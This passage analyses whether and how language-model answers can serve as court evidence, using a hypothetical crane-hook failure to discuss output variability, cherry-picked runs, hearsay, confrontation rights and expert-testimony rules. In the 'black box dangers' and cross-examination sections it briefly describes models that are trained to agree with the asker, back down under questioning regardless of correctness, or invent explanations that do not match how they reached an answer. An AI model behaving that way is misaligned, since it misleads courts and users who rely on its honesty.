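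Separating an effect of wording from ordinary noise takes repeated runs. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models questions about contracts and varied how many answers they had to give at once and in what order. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, two of these changes altered 7 and 5 of 90 answers. But when the same request was repeated unchanged, 6 of 90 answers differed in one arrangement and 9 in another. Someone who had tried each arrangement only once could easily have mistaken this noise for an effect of the format.

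Finally, the model itself may change. Companies sometimes update their products without announcing it, and once they withdraw an old version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. A civil trial may take place years after the lawyer printed the answer. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an older GPT model decided a simulated appeal 100 times, each time with a different seed, a number meant to make the software's random choices repeatable. When the experiment was repeated later with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes were different, although the model's overall tendencies had not changed significantly. A litigant with one case could therefore get a different outcome even when the average is stable. The experiment does not establish whether an update or the servers caused the differences.

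### How much models vary

The most relevant legal test used models that are now old. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split, changed the names, and summarised the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three models 20 times per question which party should win, with the temperature set to zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

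A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers from different runs of the same model found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. The human judges had also disagreed about these cases, which partly excuses the models. But a party who shows the court only one such answer hides how close the question is.

Newer models often give much more consistent answers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested the two models on 15 questions about bird flu, with 30 runs of each prompt and five reformulations of each question. The answers stayed consistent in meaning. But the reformulations mainly changed how the models were told to reason, so the result does not show that the models would stay consistent if a lawyer asked leading questions.

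*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how particular people would answer two survey questions, making each prediction ten times. It measured consistency using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

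The newest models still vary on some tasks. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) ran 70 prompts five times each. Two runs of the same prompt gave different judgements about 8% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5 and 9% with Claude Haiku 5.5, but never with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even when all five judgements agreed, the passages a model cited in support sometimes changed, on as many as 30 prompts. A lawyer who checks only whether the model repeats "corrosion" could therefore miss that its reasons change.

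These results do not give a court a consistency figure for the crane answer, so the lawyer has to repeat the original question on the same model.

### How many runs, and who chooses them

Suppose the lawyer runs the question 20 times and gets "corrosion" 17 times. The observed agreement is 85%, but another 20 runs might give 15 or 19. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty the small number of runs leaves. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

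(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, 0.85, *n* is the number of runs, 20, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.794 ± 0.154, or about 64% to 95%. With 85 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 77% to 91%. A single printout is one out of one, which gives an interval of 21% to 100%.

The interval describes how often this model answers "corrosion" under these conditions. It does not give the probability that the hook corroded, and it does not cover a version the company releases next month.

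All of this assumes that the lawyer reports every run. Suppose instead that the model's answer is corrosion in only 20% of runs, and the lawyer keeps trying until it is. Within ten independent runs, the lawyer has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one helpful printout, which will look the same as one from a lawyer who reported every run. Even if the answer is corrosion in only 5% of runs, the chance of getting it at least once in 20 runs is about 64%.

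Running a model repeatedly and showing only a favourable answer destroys most of the value of the evidence. Suppose a model answers "corrosion" in 90% of runs when corrosion is the cause and in 20% when it is not. If a lawyer runs it once and reports the result, an answer of "corrosion" is good evidence, because it is 4.5 times as likely when corrosion is the cause as when it is not. But a lawyer who runs it ten times and shows only a favourable answer will almost certainly get one if corrosion was the cause, and will get one 89% of the time if it wasn't. The ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.1, so the printout is nearly worthless as evidence even though it is authentic.

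Before seeing any answers, the lawyer should write down the model, the prompts, the number of runs and the rule for sorting the answers, and send this plan to the other side. The prompts should include several neutral wordings, with the options in different orders, and ideally one wording that the opponent chooses. Each run should start in a new conversation, because an earlier answer can influence a later one. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) recommends reporting multiple runs because a single one can hide both the variation and the worst result.

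Running each of five wordings 20 times would be a reasonable start, and for a short question it would cost very little compared with an expert's fee. The lawyer should report the results for each wording separately. If four wordings produce "corrosion" every time and the fifth never does, a combined total of 80 out of 100 would not show that the answer depends on the wording.

A dishonest lawyer could still test prompts in private, find a wording that works, and only then announce the plan. Company logs might expose this, but not if the lawyer used another account. Letting the opponent write some of the prompts is a better safeguard, because the lawyer can't test those in advance. A legislator who wants to cite the 4% wage forecast can likewise have a colleague who opposes the bill write some of the prompts. If 20 runs give figures from 1% to 9%, that range is more informative than the 4%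 figure.

### Agreement in meaning, and agreement on a mistake

Counting matching answers is easy when the model chooses between two parties, but harder when it writes paragraphs. "Rust weakened the hook" and "the failure resulted from corrosion" share few words but give the same diagnosis. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The tester collects several answers and groups those that imply one another, often with a second model's help. The simplest version of the calculation adds up −*p* log₂ *p* across the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers.

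If all 20 answers give corrosion as the cause, the entropy is 0, even if their wording varies. If 17 give corrosion, two overloading and one a manufacturing defect, it is about 0.75. An even split among the three causes gives 1.58, the highest possible value for three groups. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai also score 1.58. A high score is a warning that the model may be guessing.

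A low score is much less informative, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* therefore counted consistently correct answers separately from those that were merely consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 21 of 30 contract questions correctly all twelve times. A simple consistency score would also have counted any question on which the model gave the same wrong answer twelve times.

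The prompt can cause a consistent mistake too. Suppose the crane's load records show that the operator lifted twice the rated weight on the morning of the accident, and the lawyer gives the model only the maintenance file and the photographs of rust. The model might answer "corrosion" in all 20 runs, with an entropy of 0. Another hundred runs would not reveal the error, but adding the load records to the prompt might.

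## Whether the hearsay rule applies to a machine's statement

Once the paralegal has shown that the printed page is genuine, the servicing firm's lawyer may object that it is hearsay. Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Rule 802 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes it unless an exception applies. American judges will usually reject the objection because the federal definition covers only statements by people, even though the crane owner wants the jury to believe an answer from something that is not in court.

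### Why courts exclude hearsay

Suppose a crane operator tells a friend over dinner that the hook is rusted through, and the friend repeats this at trial. The jury has to rely on the operator without hearing from him. He may have seen the hook only from the ground, in poor light, or confused it with one he inspected last year. He may have lied because he dislikes the firm that services the crane. Or he may have said "rusted through" when he meant that the hook had a brown stain. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth calls these faults of perception, memory, sincerity and expression the "hearsay dangers", and notes that they also affect testimony given in court.

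If the owner calls the operator as a witness, the operator swears to tell the truth, the jurors watch him speak, and the firm's lawyer can ask where he was standing. The questioning probably helps the jurors more than watching him does. Roth said on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast that demeanour is a "fraught" guide to credibility, since a juror may take a lack of eye contact for dishonesty when the witness means it as politeness.

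Hearsay law is more lenient when the speaker is there to answer questions. Minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describe a change to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) under which courts would no longer exclude as hearsay the earlier inconsistent statements of any witness who testifies. The change was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 if it received final approval. Under the new rule, if the operator told the jury that the hook had looked fine, the owner could use what the operator said at dinner as proof that it was rusted.

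Other exceptions cover situations that supposedly make one of the dangers less likely. Someone who shouts a warning as a load falls has no time to invent a lie, and a company that depends on its own maintenance log has a reason to keep it accurate. Roth thinks most of these exceptions rest on tradition and lack empirical support.

### Why a machine's output is usually not hearsay

Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and a declarant as the person who made it. The leading case on machines is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border officers arrested a man who insisted he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had read their position from a GPS device and entered the coordinates in Google Earth, which placed a labelled tack on the map, north of the border. JURIST's *Brain Decoders Create a New Federal Evidence Problem* (2026) reports that the court found no assertion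 in the satellite image. The court did find one in the tack, but ruled that it was not hearsay because no person had made it. If the officer had placed the tack by hand, the court would have called it "classic hearsay".

Defendants have tried to avoid this by naming the programmer or technician as the real declarant. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), laboratory machines had detected alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood, and the defendant argued that the results were hearsay statements by the technicians. The appeals court disagreed because the technicians knew nothing about the blood except what the machines had printed. Roth agrees with the court and compares a programmer to an expert's doctoral supervisor, who influences the expert's opinions without being their author. The comparison fits a language model even better than a blood analyser, because no engineer at the AI company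 has seen the hook or could have predicted the model's answer about it.

*Malia v. State Farm* (2025) extended this reasoning to a system that uses AI. A policyholder sued State Farm for refusing a claim, and the insurer offered a report on past wind conditions from a system that combined storm models, radar data and artificial intelligence. A federal court in Tennessee held that the report was not hearsay. According to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the court treated the report as raw machine data and relied on an earlier case about fax transmission logs. That label fits a fax log better than the wind report, because the log records that a transmission took place, whereas the report was a model's estimate of what had happened. The difference doesn't matter under the hearsay rule, since no person asserted either, but the estimate can go wrong in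 many more ways.

California's hearsay rule also requires a human declarant, as Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* explains.

### A witness who repeats a chatbot's answer

The paralegal may be able to tell the jury that a language model blamed corrosion, although the hearsay rule would stop her from repeating the same opinion from a metallurgist she had shown the photographs to at a party. Rule 701 bars her from giving her own opinion on metallurgy, but she would only be reporting what she read on a screen, and she has personal knowledge of that. The judge could still exclude the answer under Rule 403 as misleading, but the rule favours admission, and judges may differ in how they apply it.

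Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, warns in a forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). The federal committee has the same worry about a witness who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button". When critics complained that the committee's draft Rule 707 would invite AI evidence without experts, Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

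The gap may be mostly theoretical so far. A witness whose testimony the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published searched for cases in which someone offered a generative model's conclusions without an expert, and had found none by January 2026. But reported opinions are a poor guide to ordinary trials, where a witness can mention ChatGPT and nobody objects. A new federal rule is not imminent either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

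### The dangers Roth finds in machines

Some courts have reasoned that hearsay law does not apply to machines because they are free of the hearsay dangers. Roth agrees that it does not apply, but rejects that reason. She argues that a machine's output can mislead a jury in three ways of its own, which she calls "black box dangers".

A machine's statement can be false by design. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. A machine can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. In one experiment, robots that gained from finding food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it. A language model's system prompt might instruct it to favour a company's products, or training on users' ratings might have rewarded it for agreeing with whoever is asking.

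Roth calls another danger inarticulateness. In her example, an eyewitness tells police he is "damn sure" that he has picked out the robber. He means about 80% sure, but a jury that never hears him explain might take it as 99%. A program that reports the "most likely" cause of death creates the same ambiguity. The crane answer seems to avoid this problem by giving a number, but a clear number can still be wrong. Roth distinguishes an unclear expression of confidence from a mistaken one, and if a model is right only 60% of the time when it outputs "90% confident", its stated confidence is clear but mistaken.

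The remaining danger is analytical error, which can be anything from a coding mistake to a bad assumption. A breath tester can misreport acetone as alcohol if its designers have not designed it to distinguish them. In a New York murder case, *People v. Hillary*, two DNA programs gave opposite results for the same sample. Roth told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast that one company blamed the conflict on the other program's unreliability, while the other company blamed the settings and assumptions used in the analysis.

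Roth wrote in 2017 that a machine does not suffer from memory loss. That is true of a breath tester, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai, which looks very much like a failure of memory.

Roth takes these dangers seriously but opposes a general ban modelled on the hearsay rule. Oaths and physical confrontation have no effect on a machine. Courts also turned to machines largely because human witnesses are unreliable, so it would be odd to exclude machines more readily than people. She would rather give the opposing party ways to inspect and test the machine.

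### Whether cross-examination would help

Furman's committee argues briefly that hearsay law doesn't apply because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This argument is too weak as it stands, since nobody can cross-examine the dead either, yet hearsay law covers what they said and excludes most of it. Roth's version is stronger. Excluding a printout would gain nothing if the same program could then produce the answer in the courtroom, whereas excluding the operator's dinner conversation pushes the owner to call the operator, whose testimony would be better evidence.

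Unlike a breath tester, a language model can answer questions. The firm's lawyer could set up a laptop in court and type, "Wouldn't overloading leave the same marks?" When a human expert backs down under questioning, jurors learn something, because experts with good grounds usually hold firm. But a model trained to please its users may back down whether or not its first answer was correct. If the lawyer asks why it originally answered "corrosion", it will compose a plausible explanation from the text of the conversation, and that explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

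In other ways a model is easier to test than any witness. An assistant can ask it the same question a hundred times in an afternoon, changing one fact each time, with no earlier question affecting the answers. A lawyer cannot do this with the operator, who would remember the first question. Testing the model this way before trial would reveal far more than an exchange in front of the jury.

### Bellin's proposal applied to the crane hook

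Bellin would fill the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence. Courts would then use the existing exceptions to decide which of these statements to admit, as they already do with statements by absent people. To offer the crane answer as evidence, the owner's lawyer would have to find an exception that covers it.

The most obvious exception to try is Rule 803(6), which covers records that a business makes routinely, at or near the time of the event, from someone with knowledge. The printout does not qualify, because the lawyer had it made for a lawsuit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record for much the same reason. The exception for excited utterances does not apply, and the one for learned treatises requires an expert witness, so the lawyer would still need the metallurgist.

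That leaves Rule 807, the residual exception. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and must prove the point better than any other evidence the party could get with reasonable effort. (Canadian judges have a similar power to admit hearsay that is both necessary and reliable.) To show trustworthiness, the lawyer could present tests of the model's accuracy on other broken hooks. But the court would almost certainly exclude the printout, because the owner still has this hook and a metallurgist can examine it under a microscope. Even if the hook had been scrapped, the metallurgist could study the photographs.

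A different output might be admitted. Suppose the servicing firm photographs every hook each month, a model records its condition, and managers order replacements from that log. An entry reading "corrosion, replace" from the month before the accident looks much more like a business record, though it is still unclear whether a model counts as someone with knowledge. Pace University's advocacy blog argues that AI output fits hearsay exceptions like this one badly because they depend on human nature and behaviour to make statements reliable. A clerk who falsifies a log, for instance, can lose a job. Managers' reliance on the log is some reason to trust it, but only if they would have noticed its errors.

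The scheme sensibly excludes an answer that a lawyer commissioned and may admit the routine log, but these results depend little on whether the model is accurate. An answer from a model that had correctly diagnosed 990 of 1,000 hooks would fail Rule 803(6) if a lawyer had asked the question, while a poor model's answer might pass because a firm had used the model every month. Rule 803(6) also requires the opponent to show untrustworthiness, whereas the party offering an expert must show that the expert's method is reliable.

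A practical advantage of the proposal is that it would bring in Rule 806, which lets an opponent attack an absent speaker's credibility as if the speaker had testified. If AI statements were hearsay, the firm could show the jury every run in which the same model blamed overloading. But a broad definition of AI could require an exception for every GPS reading, and Pace's blog warns of limiting tools that businesses and police rely on. Roth gives a more basic reason for doubt in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, where she counts absent human speakers, along with machines and animals, among the sources that evidence law already fails to test properly. Treating machine statements as hearsay would subject them to rules that, in her view, do not work well enough for people.

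Bellin's change would be a good way to stop a police officer from casually repeating ChatGPT's output. If someone has seriously tested a model, it makes more sense to examine its reliability directly.

### People's words inside a model's output

Some outputs contain hearsay. Suppose a mechanic writes in the maintenance file that the hook was pitted in March, and the model's summary repeats it. The statement is still a person's assertion made outside the hearing, even though software has repeated it. Roth treats machines that relay statements this way as conduits. The internetcases article predicts that courts will not be fooled by a litigant who uses a model to repackage a witness's account. The owner's lawyer would need a hearsay exception for the mechanic's note, which may well qualify as a business record, and should offer the note itself rather than the summary.

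The test is whether a particular person made the claim. No one whose words were in the training text asserted that this hook corroded, and there is no one the owner could call as a witness instead. So even if everything a language model produces comes from human writing, that does not make this statement hearsay many times over.

Human and machine statements are harder to separate in police reports. Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) describes software that turns body-camera recordings into a draft report, which an officer completes, edits and submits. A single sentence may combine a bystander's words, the model's summary and the officer's correction. By submitting the report, the officer adopts it as a personal statement, so ordinary hearsay law should apply. However, the officer may later remember the draft better than the event. Keeping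 the recording and the first draft would let the defence see what came from the bystander, the model and the officer.

Translation raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because every translated sentence adds a claim that its words mean the same as the original. After a contract trial in Tampa in 2026, a federal magistrate judge rejected a man's AI-assisted English translation of his own text message (Mealey's, *Magistrate Judge*, 2026). The report's headline calls the translation hearsay, but its summary attributes the ruling to a lack of authentication. On either ground, the man's interest in the case seems a better objection than his use of AI, because he could have tried several prompts and kept the version that helped him most.

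American courts often treat a human interpreter as a conduit for the speaker, after considering who supplied the interpreter and whether the interpreter was skilled or had a motive to distort, but litigants still contest this. The defendant in *US v Rovirosa Order Dismissing Indictment* (2026) argued that English versions of Spanish messages were inadmissible because the prosecution had not produced the translators for questioning. With an AI translation, there is no translator to question. But the original message still exists, so a qualified bilingual witness can check the translation and answer questions about it, and the court need not rely on the model.

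### A company's own chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

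Moffatt offered the chatbot's words because they were false, so hearsay was not the issue. But the ruling bears on whether a chatbot's output counts as the company's own statement. Suppose the servicing firm's chatbot had told the crane owner that the firm last inspected the hook in 2021, and the owner offered this to prove the firm skipped later inspections. Today that would not be hearsay, because it is machine output. If Bellin's definition became law, the owner would invoke Rule 801(d)(2), which exempts an opposing party's own statements, including those of its agents and employees and those it authorised or adopted.

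That rule was written with people in mind, and a court might hesitate to call software an agent. Roth suggests that fairness could similarly justify attributing output to the people responsible for it. This seems right for a firm that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers, since the firm cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. *Machine Speech* (Sites, 2024) shows that attribution is a problem in many areas, including defamation, copyright and forensic reports. Attribution does not make the output accurate. The chatbot may have invented the 2021 date, so the firm should be free to produce its real inspection records. The exemption would not cover the owner's own printout, because it came from a model that the firm neither ran nor endorsed.

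### Criminal trials and the right of confrontation

Suppose the falling load killed someone, and prosecutors charge the servicing firm's manager with manslaughter. They offer a model's diagnosis of the hook as evidence. The manager can invoke not only hearsay law but also the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause, which gives a criminal defendant the right to confront "the witnesses against him".

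Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Confrontation Clause has covered "testimonial" statements, broadly those whose main purpose is to establish facts for a prosecution. The prosecution must produce the person who made such a statement, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A human analyst's forensic report can be testimonial even if the analyst used machines. Coleman (2026) explains in *Human Confrontation* that the Supreme Court has not decided whether a fully automated statement can be. Justice Sotomayor noted in a 2011 case that the Court was not deciding whether prosecutors could use raw machine data, and she assumed that an expert would testify alongside it.

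In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not convey an absent analyst's testimonial findings to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such findings without mentioning them, though most have held that *Smith* forbids it. The decision makes the question more pressing because a laboratory could avoid this restriction by replacing the analyst with a model, if courts continue to hold that a machine is not a witness.

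Coleman argues that the Confrontation Clause should cover statements from machines that replace human analysts, and that the prosecution should have to call a human witness closely connected with the system. Coleman considers disclosing the code insufficient because confrontation also protects the dignity of the accused, who is entitled to face a human accuser. Welton (2024) instead tries to rebut judges' assumption that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Roth also thinks a machine can be a witness under the clause, and treats confrontation as a right to meaningful impeachment.

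Coleman's dignity argument explains why someone should take responsibility in open court for an accusation. But a witness from the AI company could not say why this run produced "corrosion". Roth points out that even a programmer on the stand may not know how the program would respond to a changed hypothetical. The manager needs a chance to run the model on other evidence, such as the load records. Coleman mentions the possibility of requiring both a human and the machine. For a language model, that seems to be the minimum needed to make confrontation worthwhile.

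### England

In English law, a statute sets the same starting point. For criminal trials, section 115 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines a statement as a representation of fact or opinion made by a person. Under section 129, if the accuracy of a machine's representation of fact depends on information that a person supplied, the court may not admit the representation as evidence of that fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate.

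Proving that the information supplied was accurate is manageable for a speed camera. For a language model, much depends on what counts as that information. If it means the maintenance records in the prompt, the prosecution can call the mechanic to testify. If it includes the training text, nobody could prove that billions of sentences were accurate, and section 129 would exclude language models' statements from criminal trials. The narrower reading seems more workable, but it doesn't address the model's own errors.

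Shilun Zhou examines the Act in an article whose abstract appears in HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026). Zhou agrees that courts should not accept chatbot opinions directly as testimony, but because chatbots lack moral motivation rather than because nobody can cross-examine them. In Zhou's view, a witness's moral motivation is part of what justifies a judge in believing testimony. Yet judges rightly rely on thermometer readings, even though thermometers have no moral motivation either. Zhou's argument therefore counts against treating a chatbot's output as testimony, but leaves open treating it as an instrument reading, provided that someone shows the instrument works.

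The Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished the exclusion of hearsay in English civil cases. Even if the court in such a case treated the model as a person, the hearsay rule would not stop the crane owner's lawyer from using its statement. The parties would instead argue about expert evidence and how much weight to give the statement.

### What to measure in place of an oath

The four hearsay dangers are still a useful list of what can go wrong, even where the hearsay rule does not apply. Each has a counterpart in language models that someone can test without calling a witness.

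| Danger in a human witness | Counterpart in a language model | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty perception | It misreads a photograph or record. | Accuracy on similar cases with known answers |
| Faulty memory | It fills a gap in its training with an invention. | Accuracy on comparable facts, and how often it admits ignorance |
| Insincerity | Its instructions or training favour a particular answer. | Honesty, including whether the answer changes with who is asking |
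| Unclear expression | "Likely" or "90%" misleads the reader. | Calibration, and whether repeated answers agree in meaning |

Good results in one row do not make up for bad results in another. A model might identify corrosion correctly in 95 of 100 photographs of broken hooks, with well-calibrated confidence, yet change its answer when the prompt mentions that the user works for the crane's owner. The accuracy test would not detect this if all its prompts were neutral. The owner's lawyer would need to repeat the test with prompts like the one that produced the printout.

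## Offering the statement through a human expert

A lawyer can offer a model's statement through an expert witness instead of asking the jury to believe a printout on its own. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* notes that most AI-generated evidence enters the courtroom through expert testimony. The crane owner's lawyer could hire an engineer who investigates broken metal, show her the model's diagnosis, and call her to testify that corrosion broke the hook. The jury would then hear from a qualified person who has sworn an oath and can answer questions. But the judge must first decide whether her opinion is reliable, which depends on how much of it is her own rather than the model's.

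### The four requirements of Rule 702

Rule 702 starts with the witness's qualifications, which can come from knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. An engineer who has spent years examining broken steel would easily qualify. The proponent must then show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. In the text that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces publishes, as amended in 2023, they are in substance:

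- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to this case.

The 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule. *Daubert* had mentioned that standard only in a footnote, according to a memorandum quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*.

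The amendment also reworded requirement (d). Judges used to consider whether the expert had reliably applied the methods, but the new text directs them to the opinion itself. Concern about forensic science was part of the reason for the amendment. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the rules committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic testimony for the President's science advisers, wanted the committee to publish standards that would keep such testimony valid and stop experts from overstating it. Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to publish them. It could not, but the eventual amendment does give judges a clearer basis for stopping overstatement. ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony* describes the effect as a tighter connection between experts'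 opinions and their methods. So even if the engineer examined the hook properly, she could not tell the jury that corrosion was 90% likely unless her method supported that number.

Requirement (a) is about the expert's own knowledge. Steel that breaks under a single heavy load usually stretches and tears, leaving tiny dimples visible under an electron microscope. A crack that grows over many lifts often leaves curved ridges, and corrosion pits the surface and thins the metal. An engineer who explains these marks and points to them on the hook is helping the jury. If she only reads out the model's answer, she contributes no expertise, since the lawyer's paralegal could do the same.

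Photographs and a maintenance file may also not be enough to meet requirement (b). Steel exposed by a break soon starts to rust, so rust on the broken surface in a photograph taken a week later does not show that rust caused the break. The engineer would want to examine the hook itself and the load records, which the lawyer may have left out of the prompt.

For requirements (c) and (d), the judge must know which method produced the opinion. If the engineer's examination supports her conclusion without the model, the judge can assess the examination, and the owner has little need for the model's answer. If her conclusion depends on the model, the owner must show that the model diagnoses broken hooks reliably. The owner must also show that the engineer used the same version of the model that was tested, with photographs and prompts similar to those in the test.

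### The *Daubert* factors

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court listed five factors a judge might consider when deciding whether a method is reliable. Six years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended the judge's duty to engineers and other non-scientific experts, and let judges choose the factors that suit the case. *Kumho* is unusually close to the crane case. An engineer examined a blown-out tyre, at first only in photographs, and concluded from its appearance that a defect had caused the blowout, not the owner's misuse. The Court accepted that experts may learn a lot by looking at tyres, but upheld the exclusion of his opinion because nobody had shown that his particular way of reading the marks was reliable.

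The table applies the five factors to an engineer whose opinion depends on the model.

| Factor | Proof that would help the owner | Proof that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Someone gave the model records of other broken hooks whose causes a laboratory had established, and compared the answers. | The engineer has found the model useful at work. |
| Peer review and publication | Independent specialists reviewed a published study of the model's diagnoses. | The developer announced that the model is good at engineering. |
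| Error rate | The test shows how often the model blames corrosion wrongly, and how often it misses corrosion. | The model's answer includes the words "90% confident". |
| Controlling standards | A written procedure fixes the version, the prompt, the documents and the number of runs. | The engineer typed whatever question came to mind. |
| General acceptance | Engineers rely on such diagnoses when safety depends on them. | Engineers use chatbots to draft their reports. |

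The owner need not succeed on every row. A new model may have no published study, and the company may replace the model before a journal can review one. A good test can make up for the lack of a study if the owner gives the servicing firm the cases, the prompts and all the answers, so that the firm's own expert can check them. But probably nothing could make up for having no test.

### Why a benchmark score does not validate the diagnosis

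The owner's lawyer may hope to avoid the cost of a test by citing a published score. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Suppose the model answered 95% of 1,000 engineering questions correctly.

An average like this can hide a weakness in the skill that matters. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 questions were about how metal breaks. The model could have answered only 10 of those correctly and still scored 950 overall by answering 940 of the other 960 correctly.

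Even a high score on those 40 questions would leave doubts. An examination question normally includes the facts needed to answer it, but here the lawyer chose which records the model received. The benchmark may have used only text, while the hook diagnosis depends on photographs. The questions and answers may also have been in the model's training text, and if so, the score partly measures memory.

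A more useful test would draw on the files of a laboratory that investigates crane accidents. A tester from outside the owner's legal team would select perhaps 200 broken hooks from the laboratory's unpublished files, all with a cause of failure established by microscope. For each hook, the tester would give the model only the sort of material the lawyer gave it. The set should include many hooks that broke from overloading and rusted afterwards, because a model is most likely to misjudge those from photographs. The tester would fix the prompt before seeing any answers.

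A poor benchmark score on related questions is still a good reason to leave the model out of the case, and an excellent score may justify paying for the test.

The owner's lawyer might object that an engineer with 30 years' experience can usually testify without producing her error rate on 200 hooks. The objection has some force, and Lander's review of forensic testimony reflected a similar worry about human examiners, some of whom had never shown how often they were wrong. But the engineer can explain which marks led her to her conclusion, and the firm's own expert can look at the same marks. A person's skill at one task is also a fairly good guide to her skill at a similar one. That is less true of language models, which can write a competent essay on corrosion and still misread a photograph of it. Until someone can examine a model's reasoning as directly as the engineer's, courts have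 to rely more on testing the model.

### General acceptance under *Frye*

Some state courts, including New York's, still use the older *Frye* test of general acceptance, as the judge did in *Weber*.

The result can depend on how the lawyers describe the method and the field. The claim that engineers use language models is true if it includes using them to draft letters. The owner needs a much narrower claim, that engineers who investigate broken metal accept that a language model can identify the cause of a break from photographs. Published guidance from a professional body would help to prove this, as would testimony from engineers who have no stake in the case. A survey showing that most engineers have a chatbot on their phones would not help, because it would not show that they accept this particular use.

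*Frye* and *Daubert* can also lead to different results. A model that had passed an excellent test last month would probably fail *Frye*, because the profession would not yet have accepted it. But a field can also accept a method that doesn't work. Forensic dentists matched bite marks to suspects for decades without good evidence that they could do it accurately. *Daubert* seems the better standard for a technology that changes every few months, provided the judge insists on seeing results for the particular task.

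### Relying on the answer and repeating it

Experts often depend on material that a lawyer could not put before the jury. A doctor diagnoses a patient partly from nurses' notes and X-rays, and a court does not usually make everyone who produced them testify. Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert base an opinion on inadmissible facts or data if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material.

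A model's diagnosis is more like an opinion than a fact, but the official comment on Rule 702 treats the reliable opinions of other experts as data. An engineer might therefore be able to rely on the model's answer if someone has shown that it is reliable. Doctors make life-and-death decisions based on X-rays, which suggests asking whether the engineer would rely on the model's answer when people's safety depended on it. Suppose the crane owner has 40 more hooks from the same batch and asks her whether they are safe. If she would send one to a laboratory before answering, she should not treat the model's reading of some photographs as sufficient for the jury.

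Rule 703 also bars the owner's lawyer from disclosing to jurors the inadmissible printout that the engineer relied on, unless its value in helping them evaluate her opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This test is much stricter than Rule 403's, which favours admission. The servicing firm's lawyer may bring up the printout, and would probably want to if the engineer's opinion depended on it.

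Rule 703 does not let an expert present someone else's opinion as her own. In *Dura Automotive v. CTS* (2002), a case about a polluted well field, a groundwater specialist relied on computer models that his colleagues had run, but he was not an expert in such models. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. The court explained that an expert may use assistants but may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". The engineer faces the same difficulty if her conclusion depends on a language model. She is an expert on steel, but not on how well the model reads photographs. The owner may need a second expert who has tested the model.

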